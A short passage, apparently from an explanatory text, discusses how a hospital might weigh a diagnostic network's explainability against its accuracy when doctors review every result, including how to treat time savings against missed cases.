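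If a doctor reviews every result, the hospital should compare how accurately doctors diagnose with each network's help. Explanations that improve those diagnoses could justify some loss in the network's own accuracy, but merely expecting an improvement does not justify setting a wider margin in advance. If the explanations only save time, the hospital has to decide how many missed cases, if any, it would accept to save that time.
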